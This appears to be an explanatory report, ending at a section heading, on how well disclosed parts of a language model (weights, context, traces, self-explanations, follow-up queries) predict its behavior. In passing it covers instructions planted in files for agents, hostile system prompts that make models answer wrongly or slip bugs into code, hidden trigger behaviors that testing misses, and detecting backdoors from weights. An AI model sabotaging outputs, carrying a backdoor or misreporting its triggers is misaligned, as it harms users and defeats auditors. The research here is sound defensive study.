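# Which disclosed parts of a language model predict what it will do

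## How a language model comes to act, and what can be disclosed about it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The program then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Chatbots produce their answers this way. AI agents do too, but other software also carries out commands the model writes, such as opening a file or sending an email, and adds the results to the text.

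People who did not build a model often have to predict what it will do. A company may want to know whether an agent with access to its mail will forward a confidential file, and a regulator may need to know how often a model gives dangerous advice. They usually rely on the model's record, which is what it wrote in reply to earlier inputs. They might also receive the numbers inside the model, its operator's instructions, or the reasoning it wrote before acting. An *artifact* here is anything about a model that someone can hand over. How much an artifact improves a prediction depends largely on where it enters the process that leads to an action.

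### One action, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that process for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. When the model runs, the request comes at the end of a much longer text, after a system message, descriptions of the available tools, instructions from the developer, rules about which folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder. This whole text, which the model works from when it acts, is called the *context*. The *system prompt* is the part at the start that contains the developer's or operator's standing instructions.

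Software cuts the context into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The *weights*, usually billions of numbers set by training, define the computation that follows. Its intermediate results, which vary with the input, are called *activations*. The final activations yield a score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary.

*Sampling settings* govern the step from scores to a single token. The temperature $T$ turns a token's score $\ell_i$ into a probability:

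$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

If three candidate tokens score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the top token's probability to about 87%. Two other settings cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Most current software then picks a token using a method that *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes. It adds random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each score and takes the token with the highest total. A random number generator produces the noise, and its starting value, the *seed*, determines all of it.

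The chosen token is added to the context, and the model repeats the computation to choose the next one. In many models the first tokens form a *reasoning trace*, also known as a chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer or action. In Bolin's example, the model first writes a short trace about the diagram, then a command to print the README file. The agent software runs the command and appends the file's contents to the context. This loop continues until the model writes a message to the user instead of another command. In *ReAct*, an early design for agents that alternate reasoning and action, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) distinguish a thought from an action by its lack of effect on the outside world. A thought affects later steps only through the context.

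The process fits in two short expressions:

$$a_t \sim P(a \mid W, c_t, s) \qquad\qquad c_{t+1} = c_t + a_t + o_t$$

Here $W$ stands for the weights, $c_t$ for the context at step $t$, and $s$ for the sampling settings. The action $a_t$ is everything the model writes at that step, including the trace, and $o_t$ is what the environment returns, such as a file, a web page, an error message, or the user's next remark. The plus signs join texts end to end. Yao and colleagues write the action as a draw from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which leaves the weights and settings implicit.

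The rule for the next context has an exception in long Codex conversations. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a conversation passes a threshold, the software replaces the old context with a shorter list of items. From then on, an auditor who has the complete *transcript* (the visible record of inputs and replies) no longer has the text the model is working from.

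### What remains unknown

An outside party with the weights, the full context, the settings and the seed can compute the model's next action, subject to small numerical differences in the *serving system*, the hardware and software that run the model. When Karvonen and colleagues recomputed outputs under a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Without the seed, a forecaster can still estimate the probability of each action but can't predict more accurately than those probabilities allow. If the model refuses a request in 70% of draws, the best forecast is a 70% chance of refusal.

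Prediction gets harder one step later, because the next context contains $o_t$, which comes from outside the model. A README file may contain ten lines of documentation, or an instruction that a stranger planted for AI agents to find. Someone with a perfect copy of the model still has to guess what text it will receive from files, web pages and people, and those guesses accumulate over forty steps. The main unknown is therefore usually the future context, which isn't in the weights.

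A reasoning trace removes a different piece of uncertainty. Split what the model writes into a trace $r$ and a final act $u$. With weights and settings fixed,

$$P(u \mid c) = \sum_r P(r \mid c)\, P(u \mid c, r)$$

A forecaster who has the trace only needs to estimate how likely an action is given that trace, rather than average over every trace the model might have written. This helps, but the trace is only available when the model is about to act.

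The artifacts also overlap. A system prompt is part of the context, and so is a reasoning trace once the model has written it. Activations are computed from the weights and context, so a person who has both and can run the model learns nothing new from receiving the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models two different inputs almost surely produce different activations at the last token, which means the activations also identify the input. The paper reports billions of comparisons on six models, none of which found two inputs with the same activations.

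Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses this to recover the input exactly. If the vocabulary is the three letters a, b and c, and the hidden text is "ab", the algorithm tries each letter in first position and finds that only "a" reproduces the first set of activations. It then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac", and finds that "ab" matches. SIPIT needs the weights and the activations for every position at one layer. The guarantee can also fail if the weights have been rounded to lower precision, a common way to save memory. Within those limits, an auditor who receives a company's weights and activations can also recover the conversations.

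### Four questions about future behavior

What counts as a good forecast depends on the question. Four of them recur:

- What will the model do next in a context the forecaster knows? This is $P(a \mid W, c, s)$ for one particular $c$. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, study a version they call rerun consistency: after one observed answer, how likely is another run on the same prompt to repeat it?
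- How often will a behavior $b$ occur across a whole deployment? The answer is an average over contexts, $\sum_c P(c)\,P(b \mid W, c, s)$, and $P(c)$, the mix of contexts that will come up, depends heavily on the users and the tools.
- How would the action change if the input changed? A regulator asks this on wondering whether a loan application would have fared differently under another name. Levy and colleagues measure it as counterfactual sensitivity: remove one segment of the prompt and see how far the probability of the original answer falls.
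- Does the model have a hidden behavior that no test has triggered? Here the forecaster wants to know whether any context exists, however unusual, in which $b$ becomes likely.

An artifact can be enough to settle one of these questions and nearly useless for another. For example, forecasting the next action in a conversation requires the exact context of that conversation, but a regulator can learn very little from that context about the deployment as a whole.

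Rare behaviors and hidden behaviors are easy to confuse because tests can miss both. If a behavior occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a test on 1,000 typical conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it, while a service with a million conversations a day will produce around ten cases daily. Running more tests of the same kind solves that problem, though it takes more work. It won't reveal a behavior that only a particular odd phrase triggers, because typical conversations don't contain the phrase. Testing every input is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ inputs that are just 1,000 tokens long. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that for complex tasks nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail. They considered that kind of incompleteness the reason people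 want explanations of a system.

### Running an artifact and reading it

*Running* an artifact means using it in the computation, by loading the weights, supplying the context and recording the output. *Rerunning* a model means doing this again on the same input or an edited one. *Reading* an artifact means drawing a conclusion from it without running the model. The reader may be a person, another language model, or a *probe*, which is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from activations.

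Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) observe in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of a model as long as the model itself does the predicting, but that humans can hardly use them. Lipton (2016) describes a stricter standard in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, that a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. Lipton doubted that even simple kinds of model meet this standard once they grow large enough. A language model with billions of weights cannot meet it.

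Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the theory behind the gap. Classical information theory puts no limit on an observer's computing power. An intercepted encrypted message therefore carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. Xu and colleagues instead restrict the observer to a family $V$ of prediction methods, and define the usable information that $X$ carries about $Y$ as

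$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

$H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the smallest average surprise (the negative log of the probability given to what actually happened) that any method in $V$ can achieve using $X$, and $H_V(Y)$ is the smallest it can achieve without $X$. The difference, $H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$, is the usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$. Decrypting a message increases its usable information, even though it adds no information in the classical sense. A model's weights resemble the encrypted message. Together with the context, they provide nearly all the usable information about what the model will do to an observer who can run it, but almost none to one who can only look at the numbers. In these terms, any tool for reading a model is an attempt to enlarge $V$, the set of methods the observer can use.

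Running a model works well for predicting what it will do, but it can take a lot of computation. To estimate a single probability, Levy and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and each edited version another ten times, and one run of a reasoning model can take thousands of tokens. Running an agent also requires a real or simulated environment that responds to its actions. More importantly, a run covers only the contexts somebody thought to supply, whereas a reader who could find a trigger in the weights would not have to guess it first.

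An artifact may mislead its reader. For reasoning traces, the literature distinguishes *faithfulness*, the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, from *monitorability*, how well an observer can infer properties of a model's behavior from its trace, actions or other records. A trace that omits most of the computation may still let an observer predict what the model will do.

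### Measuring what an artifact adds

The standard test comes from research on explanations, where Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two exercises. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and must say what change to the input would alter the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned the second exercise into a prediction task in which a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts what the model will output on an edited version of the input. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation lets an observer make this prediction.

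Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for people's incomes, first without explanations and then with them. They also added a control that earlier experiments lacked, balancing the cases between ones the classifier got right and ones it got wrong so that students couldn't do well by simply giving the true answer. Few of the five explanation methods clearly improved the students' predictions. On edited inputs, students were 63% accurate without explanations. The best method, which pointed to a similar known case, raised accuracy by 9.5 ± 8.6 percentage points. Students' ratings of an explanation did not appear to predict whether it helped them.

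Chen and colleagues applied the test to the explanations language models give of their own answers in ordinary prose. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers scored explanations by precision, the share of such related questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's actual answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached about 80% on tasks with two possible answers, and precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a reader who never saw the explanation might have guessed just as well.

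*Uplift* is the gain over that uninformed reader. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives the procedure in compact form. One forecaster $F$ predicts the model's answer to an edited input $x_{cf}$ twice, each time knowing the original input $x$ and answer $y$, and the second time also holding the explanation $e$:

$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = F(x, y, x_{cf}) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = F(x, y, e, x_{cf})$$

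Uplift is the accuracy of the second set of predictions minus that of the first. If $e$ is a system prompt, a trace or a set of activations instead of an explanation, the same subtraction measures how much that artifact adds to accuracy.

Since a high baseline leaves little room to improve, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

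$$\frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Increases in accuracy from 70% to 79% and from 90% to 93% both close 30% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of original and edited questions, the models' explanations of their own answers raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% of the gap.

Uplift can also be negative. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the explanation misled the forecaster. Mayne and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma where staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, so anyone who believed the stated principle would have forecast the wrong action.

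*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found less favorable results than the 18-model study, possibly because its tasks were different. Explanations from two Qwen models gave no uplift over the transcript alone. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped weak forecasters but hurt strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. Such harm is impossible in the theory of Xu and colleagues, where usable information is never negative because the ideal observer can ignore whatever doesn't help. Real readers don't know in advance which artifacts to ignore, so measured uplift depends on the reader as well as the artifact.

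The baseline matters even more when the forecaster is itself a language model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers from the task description and class names, with no explanations or examples. On several datasets, the forecasters scored above 70%. Half the test cases were classifier mistakes, so always giving the correct label would have scored 50%, and the forecasters had evidently matched many of the mistakes without any information about the classifier. Adding explanations changed their predictions only a little. Reporting only the score with explanations would therefore have overstated how much the explanations helped.

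Accuracy suits yes-or-no predictions, but many forecasters produce scores, which are usually judged by how well they rank cases. For example, a forecaster might score five conversations for the risk that the model will reveal a password. The model then runs once in each conversation, and ten more times in each to estimate how often it reveals the password.

| Conversation | Forecast score | Revealed in the first run | Share of ten reruns |
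|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | no | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | yes | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | no | 0.2 |
| E | 0.1 | no | 0.0 |

*AUROC* is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Two positives (A and C) and three negatives make six pairs. The forecaster orders all of them correctly except one, where B scores above C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

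*Rank correlation* compares two full orderings and runs from −1 to 1. The order is A, B, C, D, E by score and A, C, B, D, E by observed rate. B and C are each one place off, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and Spearman's formula gives $1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times (5^2 - 1)} = 0.9$. Levy and colleagues score their forecasters this way because the forecasters predict probabilities rather than single events.

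Neither number depends on the size of the scores. Dividing every score in the table by 100 would leave both unchanged, even though the forecaster would then put the riskiest conversation at under 1%. This doesn't matter when deciding which conversations to check first, but it does when estimating how often a behavior will occur in deployment.

When a behavior is rare, a detector can have a high AUROC even though most of its flags are false alarms. If a behavior occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, a detector that catches 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 1% of everything else has an AUROC of about 0.95. In 100,000 conversations, it will catch 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag 999 other conversations, so about eleven in twelve flags will be false alarms.

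## What a model's outputs alone already predict

Someone without any of a model's artifacts can usually still use the model. They can send it inputs through a website or a programming interface, read the replies, repeat an input to see whether the answer changes, and ask the model about what it just wrote. Researchers call this *black-box* access. An artifact is useful for forecasting only if it improves on the predictions a person could already make with black-box access.

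For someone who has only a model's outputs, the simplest test is to try the input they care about. A regulator who wonders whether a loan application would fare differently under another name can change the name and resubmit it, several times if the answers vary. It's hard to see how an explanation could predict the result better. But this doesn't work when there are too many inputs to try, or when nobody has the input yet. It also shows only what the model answers, not whether the answer is right, which users often want to know.

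### Follow-up questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Self-Queries*, set out to predict whether a model's answer is correct using only its outputs. The model first receives a question $x$ and gives its most likely answer $a$. The researchers then add a follow-up question $q_j$, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and record how much probability the model puts on "yes" as opposed to "no". They repeat this with about fifty follow-ups, most of them written by GPT-4, and ask each one separately. Every follow-up yields one number:

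$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x \oplus a \oplus q_j)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins texts end to end. The researchers add a few more numbers, including the model's confidence before and after answering and the probability of the answer itself. They then take questions for which they have the correct answers and fit a linear predictor, which learns a coefficient $\beta_j$ for each number:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j)}}$$

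The method can work even when the replies are false. If a model's "yes" is slightly less firm when its answer is wrong, the predictor can use the difference. Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, and the model's responses still helped to predict correctness. These responses were often less useful than responses to real questions, but sometimes more so. The method's success is therefore not good evidence that models know when they are wrong.

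The tests covered three sizes of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, all of which are now old models. On two sets of open-ended questions, the follow-up method predicted better than either a predictor that used the model's activations at the last token or one that used its probabilities over the whole vocabulary. On multiple-choice questions, it was usually the best of the methods that need only outputs, but its lead over the activation-based predictor was less consistent. It barely worked on some tasks. On HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up content, its AUROC for GPT-3.5 stayed below 0.6.

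The follow-up predictor did better than the activation predictor when the questions changed. After training on one open-ended set and testing on the other, it reached an AUROC of 0.90, while the activation predictor scored 0.49, no better than guessing. With the sets swapped, the scores were 0.79 and 0.50, but asking the model after it answered how confident it was gave 0.78 on its own, so the follow-up predictor's other fifty or so inputs added almost nothing there.

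This is weaker evidence against activations than it appears, because the rival was a single linear predictor that read one position and had to fit thousands of numbers per question, while the follow-up method had a few dozen. The follow-up method also benefited from extra computation, since each follow-up makes the model process its answer further. The result does establish that an activation-based predictor needs to be compared with this kind of questioning before anyone concludes that it uses information that the outputs don't reveal. The version published at NeurIPS 2025, *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, also covers reasoning benchmarks.

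Some companies hide token probabilities, but the forecaster can instead ask each follow-up question several times and count the yeses. In tests with GPT-3.5, this lowered AUROC by less than two points.

Sam and colleagues also used the method to detect tampering. They gave GPT models either a helpful system prompt or a hostile one that told the model to answer incorrectly, and trained a linear predictor to tell the two apart. On yes-or-no reading questions, the predictor was right 87% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 95% for GPT-4o-mini. On programming problems, where the hostile prompts told the model to slip bugs into its code, the predictor was right 99% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4o-mini. A predictor that used only the five highest token probabilities was right 85% to 95% of the time across the same tests, so the model's ordinary output already contained much of the information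 needed to detect the hostile prompts.

These conditions favored the predictor. It learned from labeled examples of both versions, which an auditor won't have without knowing what the tampering looks like. The hostile prompts also applied to every question, whereas a prompt to sabotage code for one named customer might leave the model's replies to everyone else unchanged.

### What a model's explanation adds

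A user can try to forecast a model's answer to a new question by asking it to explain an earlier answer and extrapolating from the explanation. The 18-model study by Mayne and colleagues is the best evidence that this helps. The researchers took records from seven public datasets, such as records of hospital patients and of employees who might quit, and turned each into a short description followed by a question with two possible answers. They paired most records with real ones that differed in at most two features. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer to the second question in each pair, with and without seeing its explanation for the first.

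In one pair, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet listed low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. The edited record gave the employee more education and more time at the company, and the two models now disagreed. All five forecasters predicted this correctly when they had each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the researchers swapped the explanations.

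The gain of 3.8 to 10.8 points that the study reports for its 18 models is an average over these five forecasters, and they differ a lot:

| Forecaster | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
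| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The two strongest forecasters gained about half as many points as the others, partly because they had less room to improve, but they also closed a smaller share of the gap. None of the five was the best model available at the time, so a top model might gain even less.

Part of the gain came from correcting Qwen3-32B's tendency to forecast too many changes. When the model's answer had not changed, Qwen3-32B forecast a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% with one. A forecaster who knew from past transcripts how rarely answers change might get some of that improvement without any explanation.

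The 18 models belong to five families, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The most informative test in the study replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The replacements were only slightly worse, which suggests that explanations don't help mainly by describing the model's own decision. Depending on the model family, the replacements closed 28% to 33% of the gap, and the models' own explanations closed 30% to 36%. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit was therefore available from a model that had no information about the one it was explaining. The rest is worth around one percentage point of accuracy or less in most families.

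That remainder appears to be real, since it showed up in all five model families, including Gemma 3, whose models write no reasoning trace that could have given them an advantage. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which seems right. But an outsider can get most of the improvement in forecasting by asking any capable model why someone might give that answer.

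The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Explanations closed 43% of the gap on diabetes questions but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made forecasts clearly worse. On 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five forecasters were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but the count can include pairs the forecasters would have gotten wrong anyway.

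Some of the errors were unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer twice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this randomness and not treat a single run as decisive. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of the randomness by running two models repeatedly. A forecaster who always named Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would close 78% of the gap, compared with 36% for one who read its explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the gap that remained when forecasters read the explanations.

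### People gained confidence more than accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth also tested human readers, asking 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that take some inference, like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variant, first without an explanation and then with one.

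Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference that small could easily be chance, and practice may have helped too, since the questions with explanations came second. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 5. The volunteers' notes suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a rule that GPT-4 then applied to the variant. Sometimes, however, they abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer.

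The same study reports much larger gains when language models made the predictions, across explanations from three models. GPT-3.5 improved by about 30 points and GPT-4.1 by about 15. The difference from the human result comes mostly from scoring. The volunteers had to guess every time, whereas the language models could decline, which counted as an error. In one typical condition, GPT-4.1 attempted 77% of the questions without explanations and 92% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 86% to 88%. (The attempted questions weren't the same in both rounds, so this comparison is rough.) In most of GPT-4.1's conditions, accuracy on attempted questions changed by less than five points. The explanations mainly made GPT-4.1 guess more often, much as they made the volunteers more confident.

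### Where a model's answer would change

An explanation can identify the right feature without revealing how much that feature would have to change to alter the model's answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know how much change is needed. The researchers asked seven models to make a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, and then to alter the description so that they would have answered the other way. They gave the altered description to the same model in a new conversation. They knew exactly where each model's answers switched because they had already collected its answer for every possible combination of features (between 1,600 and 1,936 in each of three datasets).

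With no further instructions, the models usually flipped their own answers by making very large changes. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it needed an expensive house, 46% of the time it chose the largest one the dataset allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That reveals almost nothing about the point at which o3 starts to call a house expensive. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little to flip the answer. On the income dataset, the average share of edits that flipped it fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

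Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, since o3 was perfect at judging which of several houses was closest to a given one. Inconsistent answers don't explain them either, since when the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. In the reasoning traces they read, DeepSeek-R1 70B treated the task as a question about some other model's boundary and didn't try to predict its own answers. Telling it explicitly to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues suspect that ordinary training doesn't encourage models to learn to predict themselves. Other researchers have since trained models specifically to do this.

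The two Mayne studies are compatible. A forecaster only needs to know the direction of a feature's effect to predict that the model will rate a longer-serving employee as less likely to leave. A patient who asks how far their blood pressure must fall before the model calls them low-risk needs the threshold. The model's own account of that threshold is unreliable, but a few queries can find it. For example, if only a house's floor area varies, in 20 steps, and larger houses never get lower predictions, five queries are enough to find where the prediction changes, by halving the range each time.

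### Forecasters that ignore the explanation

Most of these gains come from experiments in which language models stood in for human readers. That substitution is only safe if the language models use the explanations, and in the experiments of Poché and colleagues they often seemed not to. When their forecasters scored above 70% without any explanation, they had matched at least 40% of the text classifiers' errors.

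The researchers then tried three kinds of explanation (lists of concepts, important words and written reasons). The gains were small with three of the four forecasting models, and the pattern reversed with the fourth. On film reviews, the forecasters almost always gave the true label, whatever else the prompt contained. In a task about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the dentist class with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs against it. Forecasters scored 71.2% with either method. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and the forecasters couldn't solve the task themselves.

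Replacing the class names with labels like "Class_0" blocks this shortcut but creates another, because an explanation can help just by revealing which class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues wrote a dummy explanation that did only this, and it beat every genuine method even though it contained nothing about how the classifier behaves.

These findings apply only by analogy to the explanations that models give of themselves, because the forecasters had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, and the models they predicted were classifiers. The improvements in the 18-model study don't include what the forecaster could have worked out alone, because that is removed by subtracting a baseline. But they could still understate how useful the explanations are, since a forecaster that ignores a good explanation won't predict any better with it.

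Subtraction doesn't show whether an explanation helped by describing the model or by describing the task. For example, a remark that chest pain during exercise suggests heart disease will help a weak forecaster predict almost any competent model. The swapped explanations test for this, and they indicate that most of the measured gain came from describing the task. A fair estimate is that the model-specific information in a current model's explanation adds about one point of accuracy to predictions on questions close to one it has already answered.

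### Inputs nobody tried

Explanations also become less useful the further a question is from the original. Qwen3-32B's explanations closed a smaller share of the gap when Mayne and colleagues let the edited records differ in up to three features, and a still smaller share with up to five. They note that their metric measures the average case, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

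No amount of querying guarantees a correct forecast of how a model will respond to untested inputs. Suppose two models give identical replies to everything an auditor sends and differ only on inputs containing a phrase the auditor never typed. Any forecast based on those replies will be the same for both models, so it will be wrong about at least one of them when the phrase appears. Choosing each query based on earlier replies doesn't help, because those replies are identical too.

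Testing a model can put an upper limit on how often it produces a behavior that never appeared in the tests. If a behavior occurs with probability $p$ on each input, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. An auditor who sees no bad behavior in 3,000 conversations can therefore be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000. This limit applies to future conversations only if they come from the same mix.

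The auditor could also ask the model whether any phrase changes its behavior. The experiments on self-explanation give little reason to trust the answer, because they tested models with no clear incentive to misreport. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a model that had one. But the weights contain the computation that responds to the phrase, even if no one has typed it.

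## Reading the weights without running the model

Finding that computation requires access to the weights. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so an auditor needs the developer's cooperation or a legal right to inspect them. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some smaller models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, as does Mistral in France.

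A file of weights consists of large tables of numbers, and a reader can't look up what any single number means. Very different tables can also produce identical behavior. For example, reordering a layer's hidden units together with their connections changes the tables but not the output, and a layer with 16 hidden units has about 21 trillion possible orders.

Some general properties of a model can still be recovered from its weights. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites work from 2020 that predicted the accuracy of small neural networks from statistics of their weights, explaining at least 98% of the variation. But a network's overall accuracy is a poor guide to what it will do with a particular input. Kabra and colleagues tried the harder task of using a language model to infer from a network's weights what the network had learned to do.

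### A language model trained to read weights

Their experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, to read the weights. A learned conversion turned each row of each weight table into an input that Qwen could process like a word, with a label for the table it came from. The networks it read were transformers, the design behind today's language models, but were far smaller than Qwen. Each had about 2,000 weights and sorted four-token inputs into ten classes.

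Kabra and colleagues first trained the reader to predict a network's output on a given input. Such a network mostly multiplies tables of weights by lists of numbers. The reader's accuracy on a single multiplication stayed near 10%, the level of guessing, for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. Combining several operations was harder, and the reader stopped improving at 45% when it had to work through a whole block of the network at once. The block adds its result to a copy of its input, and a predictor that uses only the copy and not the block's weights scores 45.1%.

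The researchers solved this problem by splitting up the computation. The reader did one multiplication at a time, in five passes, and ordinary code did everything in between. Accuracy on new networks then reached 99%. This is closer to running a network than to reading it, since the reader was doing multiplications that any computer can do exactly, in an order set by the code. Kabra and colleagues only wanted to show that a language model can work with weights as an input. Their earlier failed attempt is at least as informative, because it gives no evidence that the reader could predict a computation's result without carrying out the steps.

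They then trained the model for a different task, detecting backdoors. A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior, usually planted on purpose, that a specific input, called its *trigger*, sets off. The model, which the researchers call a weight oracle, learned to answer 17 questions about a network, such as whether some of its units do nothing or whether it has learned a shortcut for a particular input. The roughly 4,400 networks it trained on included many with harmless oddities, such as added noise or exaggerated weights, but none with a backdoor. The closest was a network in which one token pushed the output toward a particular class wherever it appeared, which is fairly similar to a backdoor.

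In the test, a trigger token made each backdoored network choose the attacker's preferred class. The oracle answered 13 questions about each of 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, and the researchers combined the answers into a suspicion score. When the trigger was always the first token, the score had an AUROC of 0.93 ± 0.04 over five runs. Across a mix of four attacks, the AUROC was 0.81.

The table breaks down the mixed test and compares the oracle with two simple statistics. One is the overall size of the weights. The other is the strength of the network's attention pathway, which moves information between positions in the input.

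| Attack | Overall size of weights | Attention statistic | Weight oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, with training to look normal to the simple detectors | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Faint trigger that works only part of the time | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention statistic did at least as well as the oracle on the first attack, where the network has to carry the trigger's effect from the first position to the last. It did no better than guessing when the trigger was already in the last position or changed the weights only slightly. The oracle's lowest score was 0.744. An auditor rarely knows which attack to expect, so the oracle's consistency is more useful than a high score on one attack.

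The oracle was still detecting side effects of backdoors rather than the mechanism. It did worst on the attack that mostly bypasses attention, and Kabra and colleagues suspect that it had learned a rule of thumb about the attention pathway. Starting from the model that could simulate networks lowered the AUROC on the mixed test from 0.81 to 0.73, so learning to compute with weights did not help it judge them. Kabra and colleagues didn't test whether a much simpler detector, trained on the same examples, would do as well as a language model.

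False alarms would be a problem in practice. At the threshold that caught 94% of the first-position backdoors, the oracle also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 1 in 100 published models had a backdoor, only about 1 flag in 22 would be correct at these rates. Even after a correct flag, the auditor would not know the trigger or the behavior it sets off.

For networks this small, an auditor often wouldn't need the weights. To look for a first-position trigger, they could put each of the 1,000 tokens in the vocabulary first, follow it with several random continuations, and see whether any token always produces the same class. That takes only a few thousand runs. Kabra and colleagues compared the oracle only with other ways of inspecting weights, so their results don't measure how much it adds to testing a model's outputs. Reading weights would be most valuable for large models, where nobody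 can try every trigger, but the method doesn't work there yet. The oracle's input grows with the number of weights, and feeding in whole weight tables becomes impractical beyond a few million weights.

### Comparing two versions of a model

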